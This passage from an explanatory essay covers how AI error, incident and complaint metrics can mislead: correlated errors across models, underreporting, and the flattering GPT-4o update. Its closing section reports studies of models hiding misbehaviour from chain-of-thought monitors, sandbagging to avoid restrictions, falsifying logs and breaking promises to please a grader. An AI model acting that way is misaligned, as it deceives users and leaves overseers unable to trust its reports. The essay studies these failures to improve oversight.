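where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and the variance is taken across repeated runs. Suppose an overdraft costs €10. One assistant says €8 half the time and €12 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Another always says €12, so its bias is 2 and its variance is 0. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but only the first would look unreliable in a test that compares repeated answers.

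In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of error dominates as models become more capable. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on general knowledge, graduate-level science, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same errors and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

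The share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This also held when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share from variance stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias didn't change.

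Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure of incoherence is a ratio, so a nearly perfect model whose few errors are inconsistent scores close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same output to every question scores 0. The post also says that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply from the paper's team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects simple measurements to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

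The finding about longer reasoning might be due to the questions rather than the models. As *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one can.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) describes the problem that matters most to an operator, which is that a model can remain consistent while its answers drift away from the facts. If the bank changes its fees and the assistant keeps quoting the old ones, bias rises but variance does not. Kinne has a commercial interest, having founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. Kinne presents no measurements of the drift in language models, but the possibility follows directly from the formula.

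Newer models may also make more of their errors consistently. In the cloud-failure tests by Bi and colleagues, most of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors came from cases it got wrong every time. This result covers only one model on one kind of task, but the model is newer than any Hägele and colleagues tested.

Consistent errors also weaken the controls that operators rely on. Retries, for example, remove most failures only if each attempt fails independently. If the model fails on the same 20% of questions at every attempt, the visible failure rate stays at 20%.

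### A hundred steady banks

Suppose 100 banks each run their own assistant. Each bank's complaint rate has a variance of σ² over time, and any two rates have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of n rates contains n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the banks' complaint rates are independent, most of their fluctuations cancel in the average. Now suppose all the banks switch to the same supplier's model, which is better than their old ones, so each bank's variance halves. But a faulty update affects every bank in the same week, so their complaint rates become correlated. The last column of the table shows how many independent banks would average out their fluctuations equally well.

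| 100 banks | σ² | ρ | Variance of average | Equivalent independent banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Shared model, very weak correlation | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 50 |
| Shared model, weak correlation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 9 |
| Shared model, moderate correlation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.154 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.01 cancels the benefit that halving each bank's variance has on the variance of the average. At 0.3, the variance of the average is 15 times what it was with separate models. If the average is normally distributed and weeks are independent, it will be at least one unit above its mean about once every three and a half years. With separate models this would practically never happen.

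No bank could see the danger in its own chart, because its complaint rate really has become steadier. A regulator or the shared supplier could spot the danger by comparing the banks' charts week by week.

Correlation does not change the expected number of complaints. It matters only if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures spread over time. That is plausible if the supplier's engineers have to help 100 banks at once, or if customers can't avoid the problem by switching banks. Correlation hardly matters for a harmless fault such as clumsy wording.

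### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for a single user than any alternative. This can happen without an unexpected shock.

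Using different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

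Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even when each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, that figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Monoculture can also benefit applicants, because those who receive several offers can choose among them.

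More direct measurements also show strong correlations:

- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula above, averaging three such forecasts would reduce the error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% for independent ones. Part of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.
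- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 among 15 larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1.

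Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong models is always even, but they are all wrong on a quarter of questions if that number is always odd. The variance formula has the same limitation because it uses only pairs.

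In a test of 67 models, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on pairs of AI models predicted about 2%. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but every model failed on 10 of them when Chen removed the options. The bank's customers don't offer the assistant a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all models fail together.

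It is unclear how much of this similarity comes from the models themselves, because even unrelated models tend to fail hard questions and pass easy ones. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for each question's difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the excess correlation shrank considerably and became slightly negative for some pairs. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to disappear, but it returned as they added more varied models to the comparison.

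The cause of simultaneous wrong answers doesn't matter to the customers who get them, but it affects the remedy. A second supplier can help if a mistake comes from one family of models, but not if every model gets the question wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose suppliers. It measures how well two models' responses compress together, which indicates how much structure they share. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of their responses did not help predict shared mistakes after accounting for structure. Teams of five models chosen for differences in structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams.

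Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Chen had three models of unequal quality vote on a hard benchmark, the result was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three.

Shared errors can also make a metric look better than it should. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If the bank uses such a grader to calculate its error rate, the chart will omit the errors that the grader shares with the bank's model.

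These studies compared errors across questions, whereas ρ in the formula is the correlation between complaint rates over time. Two banks with similar models but different customers could have nearly independent complaint rates in most weeks, and then see their models fail together after an update or a new kind of fraud. The correlation could therefore be much lower in quiet weeks than in a crisis. No published study appears to have measured it in either case for deployed AI services.

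### Can outputs collapse without warning?

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that systems that reinforce their own outputs can lose variety suddenly, with no critical slowing down beforehand. If this is right, rising variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) would give no warning of this kind of failure.

Their model has N possible outputs, each with a probability p. In every round, the probabilities change to

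new p = (1 − b) × p^a / (sum of all p^a) + b/N

The exponent a sets how strongly common outputs reinforce themselves, and b is the share of fresh data, spread evenly over all outputs. One round multiplies a small deviation from equal probabilities by (1 − b)a, so deviations die out if this factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With 50 outputs and b = 0.003, the threshold is a = 1.003. Just above it, the system settles with one output at 82% probability, and the effective number of outputs drops from 50 to about 3.

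The formula for the threshold contradicts the claim that there is no slowing down, because it implies ordinary critical slowing down. The factor (1 − b)a is the fraction of a small deviation that remains after one round, and it approaches 1 at the threshold. A deviation halves in one round at a = 0.5, in about six rounds at a = 0.9 and in 53 rounds at a = 0.99. If small random shocks of constant strength hit the system, the AC1 of each output's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.90 and then 0.99 across these values of a, and the variance of that probability would grow 29-fold.

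Truong and Truong argue that slowing down occurs only before gradual transitions, and that this transition is a jump. But the equation by Clarke and colleagues in the first table also produces a jump, and its recovery rate still falls to zero as the jump approaches.

A collapse could still come without warning for other reasons. Entropy is at its maximum when all outputs are equally likely, so small deviations barely change it, and the slowdown might not show on a chart of entropy. A large shock could also push the system into the collapsed state before it reaches the threshold, because both states are stable just below the threshold. A developer who changes the training method between two models could also cross the threshold in one step.

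The model's assumptions fit real systems poorly. Languages use some words more often than others, and fresh data is not spread evenly over all possible outputs. The model also assumes that each round of training reproduces the sampled probabilities exactly, which rules out the chance losses that make rare cases vanish first. Truong and Truong tested their theory on a real neural network, but the network had only two layers and a vocabulary of 50 items, and it collapsed at a threshold about 15% higher than predicted.

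The model also applies only to assistants whose developers retrain them on their own outputs. It describes successive generations of AI models, so at about two major releases a year, it would take decades to collect enough readings to estimate AC1. Truong and Truong's advice to preserve variety instead of waiting for a warning is therefore sensible, even though their main argument for it fails.

### When narrower answers are better

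Users often want less variety. Jiang and colleagues sorted real questions to a chatbot and classified 8,817 of them, about a quarter, as having a single valid answer. A customer who asks about an overdraft fee wants the correct figure, and would lose trust in an assistant that gave a different one each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random and unhelpful responses, even for open-ended questions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the narrowing of outputs as beneficial in some cases and harmful in others.

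Operators can also recover some of the lost variety. In one technique, verbalized sampling, the operator asks a model to list several answers with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded their requests, for example by telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check the answers' quality.

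Variety is most valuable when a first answer has failed. If the bank's assistant can't find a missing payment, it needs to try a different explanation, and a model that keeps giving the same one will waste every retry. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives this as a reason to preserve variety for difficult problems. The bank could require identical answers about fees and still have the assistant list several possible causes when a payment goes missing.

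## Incident and complaint counts that fall because less is reported

Incident and complaint counts leave out unreported problems, just as an error rate leaves out mistakes that the automated grader shares with the model. If incidents become less likely to be reported, the count becomes lower and steadier even though just as many occur.

### How lost reports reduce variance

Suppose N incidents happen in a month, and each enters the count with probability q, independently of the others. *Characterization of count data distributions involving additivity and binomial subsampling* (2007) calls this independent thinning. If N has mean μ, the count has mean qμ.

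The variance of the count over time has two parts. Even if the same number of incidents happened every month, the number reported would vary by chance, which contributes q(1 − q)μ. Changes in the number of incidents contribute q² times the variance of N.

The dispersion index F is the variance of a count divided by its mean. It is 1 for independent random events and larger when events cluster, for instance because one bad release causes many incidents in the same month. If F describes the incidents that really happen, their variance is Fμ, so

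variance of the count = q(1 − q)μ + q²Fμ

Dividing by qμ gives

dispersion index of the count = 1 + q(F − 1)

Suppose the bank's assistant causes an average of 100 incidents a month, with F = 4. If staff report half of them (q = 0.5), the reported count has a mean of 50 and a variance of 125. If q drops to 0.1, the mean falls to 10 and the variance to 13, even though the service has not changed.

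The clustering almost disappears as well, with the dispersion index of the count falling from 2.5 to 1.3. A bad month with 140 incidents used to produce about 70 reports, 20 more than usual. Now it produces about 14, only four more than usual, which could easily be luck. If the incidents were independent to begin with, thinning would leave the index at 1, because a thinned Poisson count is still Poisson, as *Joseph Mecke's last fragmentary manuscripts* (2017) confirms.

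Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) falls too. Thinning multiplies the covariance between one month and the next by q², so

AC1 of the count = AC1 of the incidents × qF/(1 + q(F − 1))

The table applies these formulas to incidents with F = 4 and an AC1 of 0.5.

| Case | Incidents per month | q | Mean count | Variance | Dispersion index | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 125 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
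| Less reporting | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Fewer incidents | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| More incidents, less reporting | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 26 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Fewer incidents, better reporting | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 200 | 3.7 | 0.49 |

An analyst who trusted the linear model would calculate from the AC1 in the second row that recovery had become twice as fast. In the fourth row, incidents have doubled, but the chart still looks much better than it did at the start.

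The second and third rows have the same mean but different variances, so the dispersion index could in principle distinguish lost reports from a real improvement, but the bank would need a lot of data. With two years of monthly counts before the change and two years after, the difference between 2.5 and 1.3 is only about 1.4 standard errors. A real improvement might also remove the clusters first, which would lower the index in the same way.

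The count does vary more relative to its mean when reports are lost, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean in the first row and 36% in the second. A plot of percentage changes would therefore look more erratic, even though a plot of the number of incidents would look calmer.

Variance can also fall while the average count stays the same. Suppose q averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of 0.1 from month to month, because staff report more after a reminder or an alarming news story. This raises the variance by about 103, to 228. If the bank then installs an automatic log that always captures half of the incidents, the variance drops back to 125. Limited capacity can reduce the variance even more. If the bank receives 50 reports a month but its staff can classify only 40, the official count will soon be exactly 40 every month, while the backlog grows by ten a month.

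### Injuries that workers do not report

Workplace injuries provide some of the best evidence of how far the reporting probability can fall in practice. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies from the United States. Depending on the study, 20% to 91% of workers did not report an injury or illness to management or claim workers' compensation, the insurance that covers treatment and lost wages.

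The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 20% comes from apprentice carpenters, who said whether they had told management about injuries at any time in their careers. The 91% comes from nursing-home workers with recent low back pain, most of whom had not filed a compensation claim. Workers report serious injuries more often. In a Michigan study, 74% of people with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition had filed no claim, compared with 25% of those who missed more than a week of work.

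Workers who didn't report a problem said they thought it was minor or part of the job, didn't know how to report it, or found the procedure too much trouble. Some also feared the consequences or doubted that a report would help. People who have decided not to complain about a product would probably recognize these reasons.

Injuries can be more likely to go unreported in workplaces with a poor safety climate. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a study by Probst and colleagues in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. At those rates, if one organisation of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the first would record 19 and the second 53, so the one with the worse climate would look almost three times as safe.

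If the probability that a case is reported stays constant, underreporting doesn't create a false trend, because it reduces every year's count by the same proportion. This matters for the official US figures, in which private employers reported 2.4 million nonfatal cases for 2025, the fewest since the series began in 2003 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, 2026). *An update on SOII undercount research activities* describes earlier Bureau research, which found that the survey behind these figures misses some cases but couldn't establish how many.

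Despite that gap, much of the decline from 2024 to 2025 is probably real. About half of it came from respiratory illnesses, which had jumped to 429,000 cases in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and were down to 17,500 by 2025. The rest of the decline could reflect safer work or less reporting, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### Fewer minor accidents, more deaths

Deaths are much harder to overlook than cuts and sprains, so researchers have compared the two. If minor accidents fell because safety improved in general, deaths should usually fall too.

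Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that the fatality rate in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991 tended to be higher when recorded non-fatal accidents were less frequent, a statistically significant relationship. Under-reporting of minor accidents could produce this pattern, and they warn that such statistics partly reflect how people decide what to record. But their main explanation is that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. The fatality rate also rose as the volume of building work declined, so changes in the industry may have affected the two kinds of accident differently.

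Airline data point weakly in the same direction. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Airlines with more reported incidents per departure had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths, with a correlation of −0.10. For serious non-fatal accidents, the correlation was −0.34.

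These figures support the conclusion that an airline's incident rate is a poor predictor of its risk of a fatal crash, but they don't show that having more incidents makes an airline safer. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.63 to be statistically significant. Fatal crashes were also so rare that, even over a decade, Barnett and Wang could not distinguish differences in death risk among the largest domestic airlines from chance.

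In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten US construction firms. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. They found that 96–98% of the variation in TRIR was random and that it had no discernible association with deaths.

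Small numbers explain much of this. A company with five recordable injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34. With so much noise in the injury rate and so few deaths, even a real link between the two could be hard to detect. For the same reason, a fall from five incidents to two is weak evidence of a real change, on a building site or at an AI company.

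The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had operated for a long period with no reported injuries before it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers (Dekker and Tooma, 2022). *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety* (Dekker and Tooma, 2022) also describes how bonuses for low injury numbers, or fear of losing contracts, can put pressure on workers and supervisors not to report injuries.

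The rig's record doesn't prove that anyone hid injuries. The injury count could have been accurate and still have measured the wrong hazard, because slips, falls and cuts are weak evidence of whether a well can hold back high-pressure gas. One disaster also doesn't show that good records predict disasters, since many other rigs had good records and did not explode. Dekker and Tooma worry that managers who watch only such a count may overlook other risks, and that a count of zero gives them nothing to correct, but they don't claim that low counts cause accidents.

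### What public counts of AI incidents measure

Nobody has a complete list of the harms that AI systems cause. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news stories and public submissions, and groups reports about the same event into one incident. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects cases from the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what someone has made public or volunteered.

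Counts of AI incidents have been rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, or about one a day in 2025. The OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, or about 14 a day, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The two databases use different methods and definitions, and the OECD monitor also includes hazards, meaning potential dangers.

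Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three quantities that a raw count mixes together. In the notation used here,

average count = exposure × harm per exposure × q

where exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 could come from wider use, more dangerous systems, more reporting, or some combination. A flat count is just as ambiguous. If use doubles and the reporting probability halves, the average count stays the same while twice as many people come to harm.

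Their test case shows how much one disclosure can affect a count. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries described many cases at once. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Without such disclosures, the count would have been lower even though users would have been no safer.

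Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends in harm and exposure, because a constant bias affects both periods equally. That helps only while reporting is stable. If use grows and reporting declines, an analyst who doesn't correct for the decline may classify a worsening problem as "mitigating", their term for growing exposure with falling harm per exposure.

Media attention can move the count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, explains that public interest in AI brings more incidents into the database, but that journalists may lose interest in each new case as AI becomes routine. For example, the first lawyer to submit case citations invented by a chatbot made international news, but the hundredth might appear only in court records. The proposal suggests that under-reporting is probably the larger effect.

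*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search data to separate spikes in attention from changes in risk. It also corrects for late reports, which can lag an event by days or months. Without that correction, the latest months look too good. If only 60% of incidents enter a database within a month, a steady incident count will appear to fall by 40% in the most recent month.

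News coverage also favours some companies and some kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An error at OpenAI is more likely to make the news than the same error at a regional bank. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that someone can report. If companies eliminated dramatic failures but dependency grew, the incident count could fall while total harm increased.

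### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting could make the counts less dependent on journalists, but the current requirements are narrow. The table summarises them, based mostly on the account by Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
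| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the original Act |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. In May 2026 they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. If the bank's assistant misquoted an overdraft fee, the error would normally fall outside all four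 duties.

A new reporting duty can also raise a count by itself. In June 2010, the National Health Service (NHS) made it mandatory to report deaths from patient-safety incidents. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* shows that reported deaths rose by 30% over the next two years, from 698 to 912 a quarter. Reports of all kinds rose by 17%, although most of them were still voluntary, so the duty probably explains only part of the rise in reported deaths. Anyone who compares AI incident counts before and after one of the dates in the table will also have to separate the effect of a new duty from other causes.

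### Why users stop complaining

For most AI services, complaints matter more than reports required by law, and dissatisfied customers don't have to complain. Four kinds of change in user behaviour can reduce complaints. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the size of the effects.

Complaint rates can fall because unhappy users leave. Suppose the bank's assistant has 100,000 users and serves 10,000 of them badly, perhaps because they ask about complicated mortgages. Each month 5% of this group complain, compared with 0.2% of the others, so the overall complaint rate is 0.68%. If 5,000 of the badly served users give up on the assistant, the rate falls by a third, to 0.45%, although the service has not improved. The bank could detect this loss by recording who stopped using the assistant and what they had last asked it.

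Customers who stay may learn to rephrase a question three times, avoid topics on which the assistant is weak, or check its figures on the bank's website. The assistant hasn't improved, but its users now do some of the correction themselves, and the bank neither pays for nor records this control effort.

Users may also come to trust the assistant too much. If it is usually right, they have less reason to check its answers and may notice a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 3%, but the share of errors that users notice falls from 40% to 20%. Noticed errors then fall by 70%, from 2% of answers to 0.6%, while unnoticed errors fall by only 20%, from 3% to 2.4%. Complaint counts would therefore exaggerate the improvement in the service.

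Finally, even a perfect complaint form would not help when users like an answer that harms them, because the people who could report the problem are satisfied.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o that it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans.

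In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. The standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

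User ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that trains a model to earn good ratings can't treat those ratings as independent evidence that the model is good.

The harm became obvious when people posted examples of the flattery online and others recognised the pattern. Users may enjoy a compliment to themselves but can tell that something is wrong when they see the same extravagant praise for someone else's terrible business plan. OpenAI did not publish how much its ratings fluctuated, so the episode is evidence about a metric's level rather than its variance.

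*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common.

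Users rated conversations with disempowering potential higher than others. Ratings did fall below the normal level when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's judgement or sent a message it had written for them, and often regretted it. But ratings stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, because people wouldn't know to complain about a belief they still think is true.

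The classifier measured potential harm, and the team could not see what happened to users after the conversations. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Even so, the study gives operators a reason not to treat ratings as a safety metric, especially for personal advice. If an assistant got better at telling people what they wanted to hear, its complaint rate could fall and settle near zero.

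### When better reporting raises the count

A rising incident count can be good news. The NHS set up a national system for patient-safety reports in 2003. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1.09 million in 2013 alone. The count rose because more hospitals had joined the system and staff had become more willing to report, clearly not because English hospitals had become many times more dangerous in a decade.

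Hospitals whose staff said management encouraged reporting had somewhat higher reporting rates (a correlation of 0.26), and those that punished people involved in incidents had lower rates (−0.18). A low count could therefore mean that staff are afraid to report. But reporting rates had practically no correlation with death rates (−0.01), so hospitals with more reports were not measurably safer. Howell and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

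Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at the major US domestic airlines doubled, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds, according to Barnett and Wang. They don't explain the rise. Better reporting may have contributed, and may even have helped airlines prevent crashes, but their figures can't show that.

The last row of the table near the start of this section shows what such an improvement could look like at the bank. Suppose the bank moves the complaint button back to the main screen, thanks staff who report problems, and fixes the faults they find. Incidents fall from 100 to 60 a month, but the reporting probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. As a result, every number on the dashboard gets worse, with the average count rising from 50 to 54, its variance from 125 to 200, and its AC1 from 0.40 to 0.49.

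A manager whose bonus depends on that dashboard would have a reason to undo the changes. To avoid this, the bank could mark on the chart the date of every change to its reporting process, and judge the new process by how many known problems it catches instead of how many reports it produces.

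## Models and organisations that learn to satisfy the monitor

A manager whose bonus depends on low numbers on a dashboard gains from anything that lowers them, whether or not it prevents incidents. Developers can create the same incentive for an AI model by rewarding it during training for avoiding a monitor's flags. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

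As with incident counts, a fall in flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If a model misbehaves in a share m of conversations and the monitor flags each case with probability q, the flag rate is m × q, ignoring false alarms. When m is 20% and q is 0.8, the flag rate is 16%. It drops to 3.2% if m falls to 4%, or if m stays at 20% and q falls to 0.16. In weekly samples of 1,000 conversations, the sampling variance of the flag rate falls by 77% in both cases.

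Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. Penalising a model for being flagged therefore reinforces both good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. When the misbehaviour itself earns reward, hiding it can earn more than stopping. For example, a model that cheats on a coding test gives up the reward for passing if it stops cheating, but keeps it if the monitor stops recognising the cheat. The risk is smaller when developers can check the behaviour directly, because the chance of detection then has little room to fall.

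### Penalties on visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for these signs can make its misbehaviour harder to see without stopping it. A falling flag rate is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour if developers have trained the model against the same monitor. Such a fall may still reflect real improvement, and the finding is little evidence about monitors that played no part in training.

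OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks the model o3 through training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, beyond what the scenario mentions. Metagaming became more common during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities. The table compares o3 at the end of that stage with the released model, which had also gone through safety training.

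| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the first test, misaligned actions almost disappeared, which is better evidence than a change in the reasoning alone. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing about oversight. In the second test, both figures rose. In a third, where o3 could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

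A monitor can also become less sensitive because a model's language changes. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. A monitor that searches for fixed phrases would miss more of the model's reasoning about oversight over time.

### Siding with the grader

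When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what models believe about the grader. Two copies of each model were trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

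The team applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

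The team then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to complete its task. The table gives the share p of runs in which the model broke the promise and, in brackets, the variance across runs, p(1 − p).

| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% (0.18) | 9% (0.08) |
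| Finishing the task | 40% (0.24) | 87% (0.11) |

The late version of the model broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A developer who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest and more consistent. Variance fell by more than half in both rows, even though the model became more honest in the first and much less honest in the second. A low flag rate may therefore not last if the model's belief about what its monitor rewards changes.

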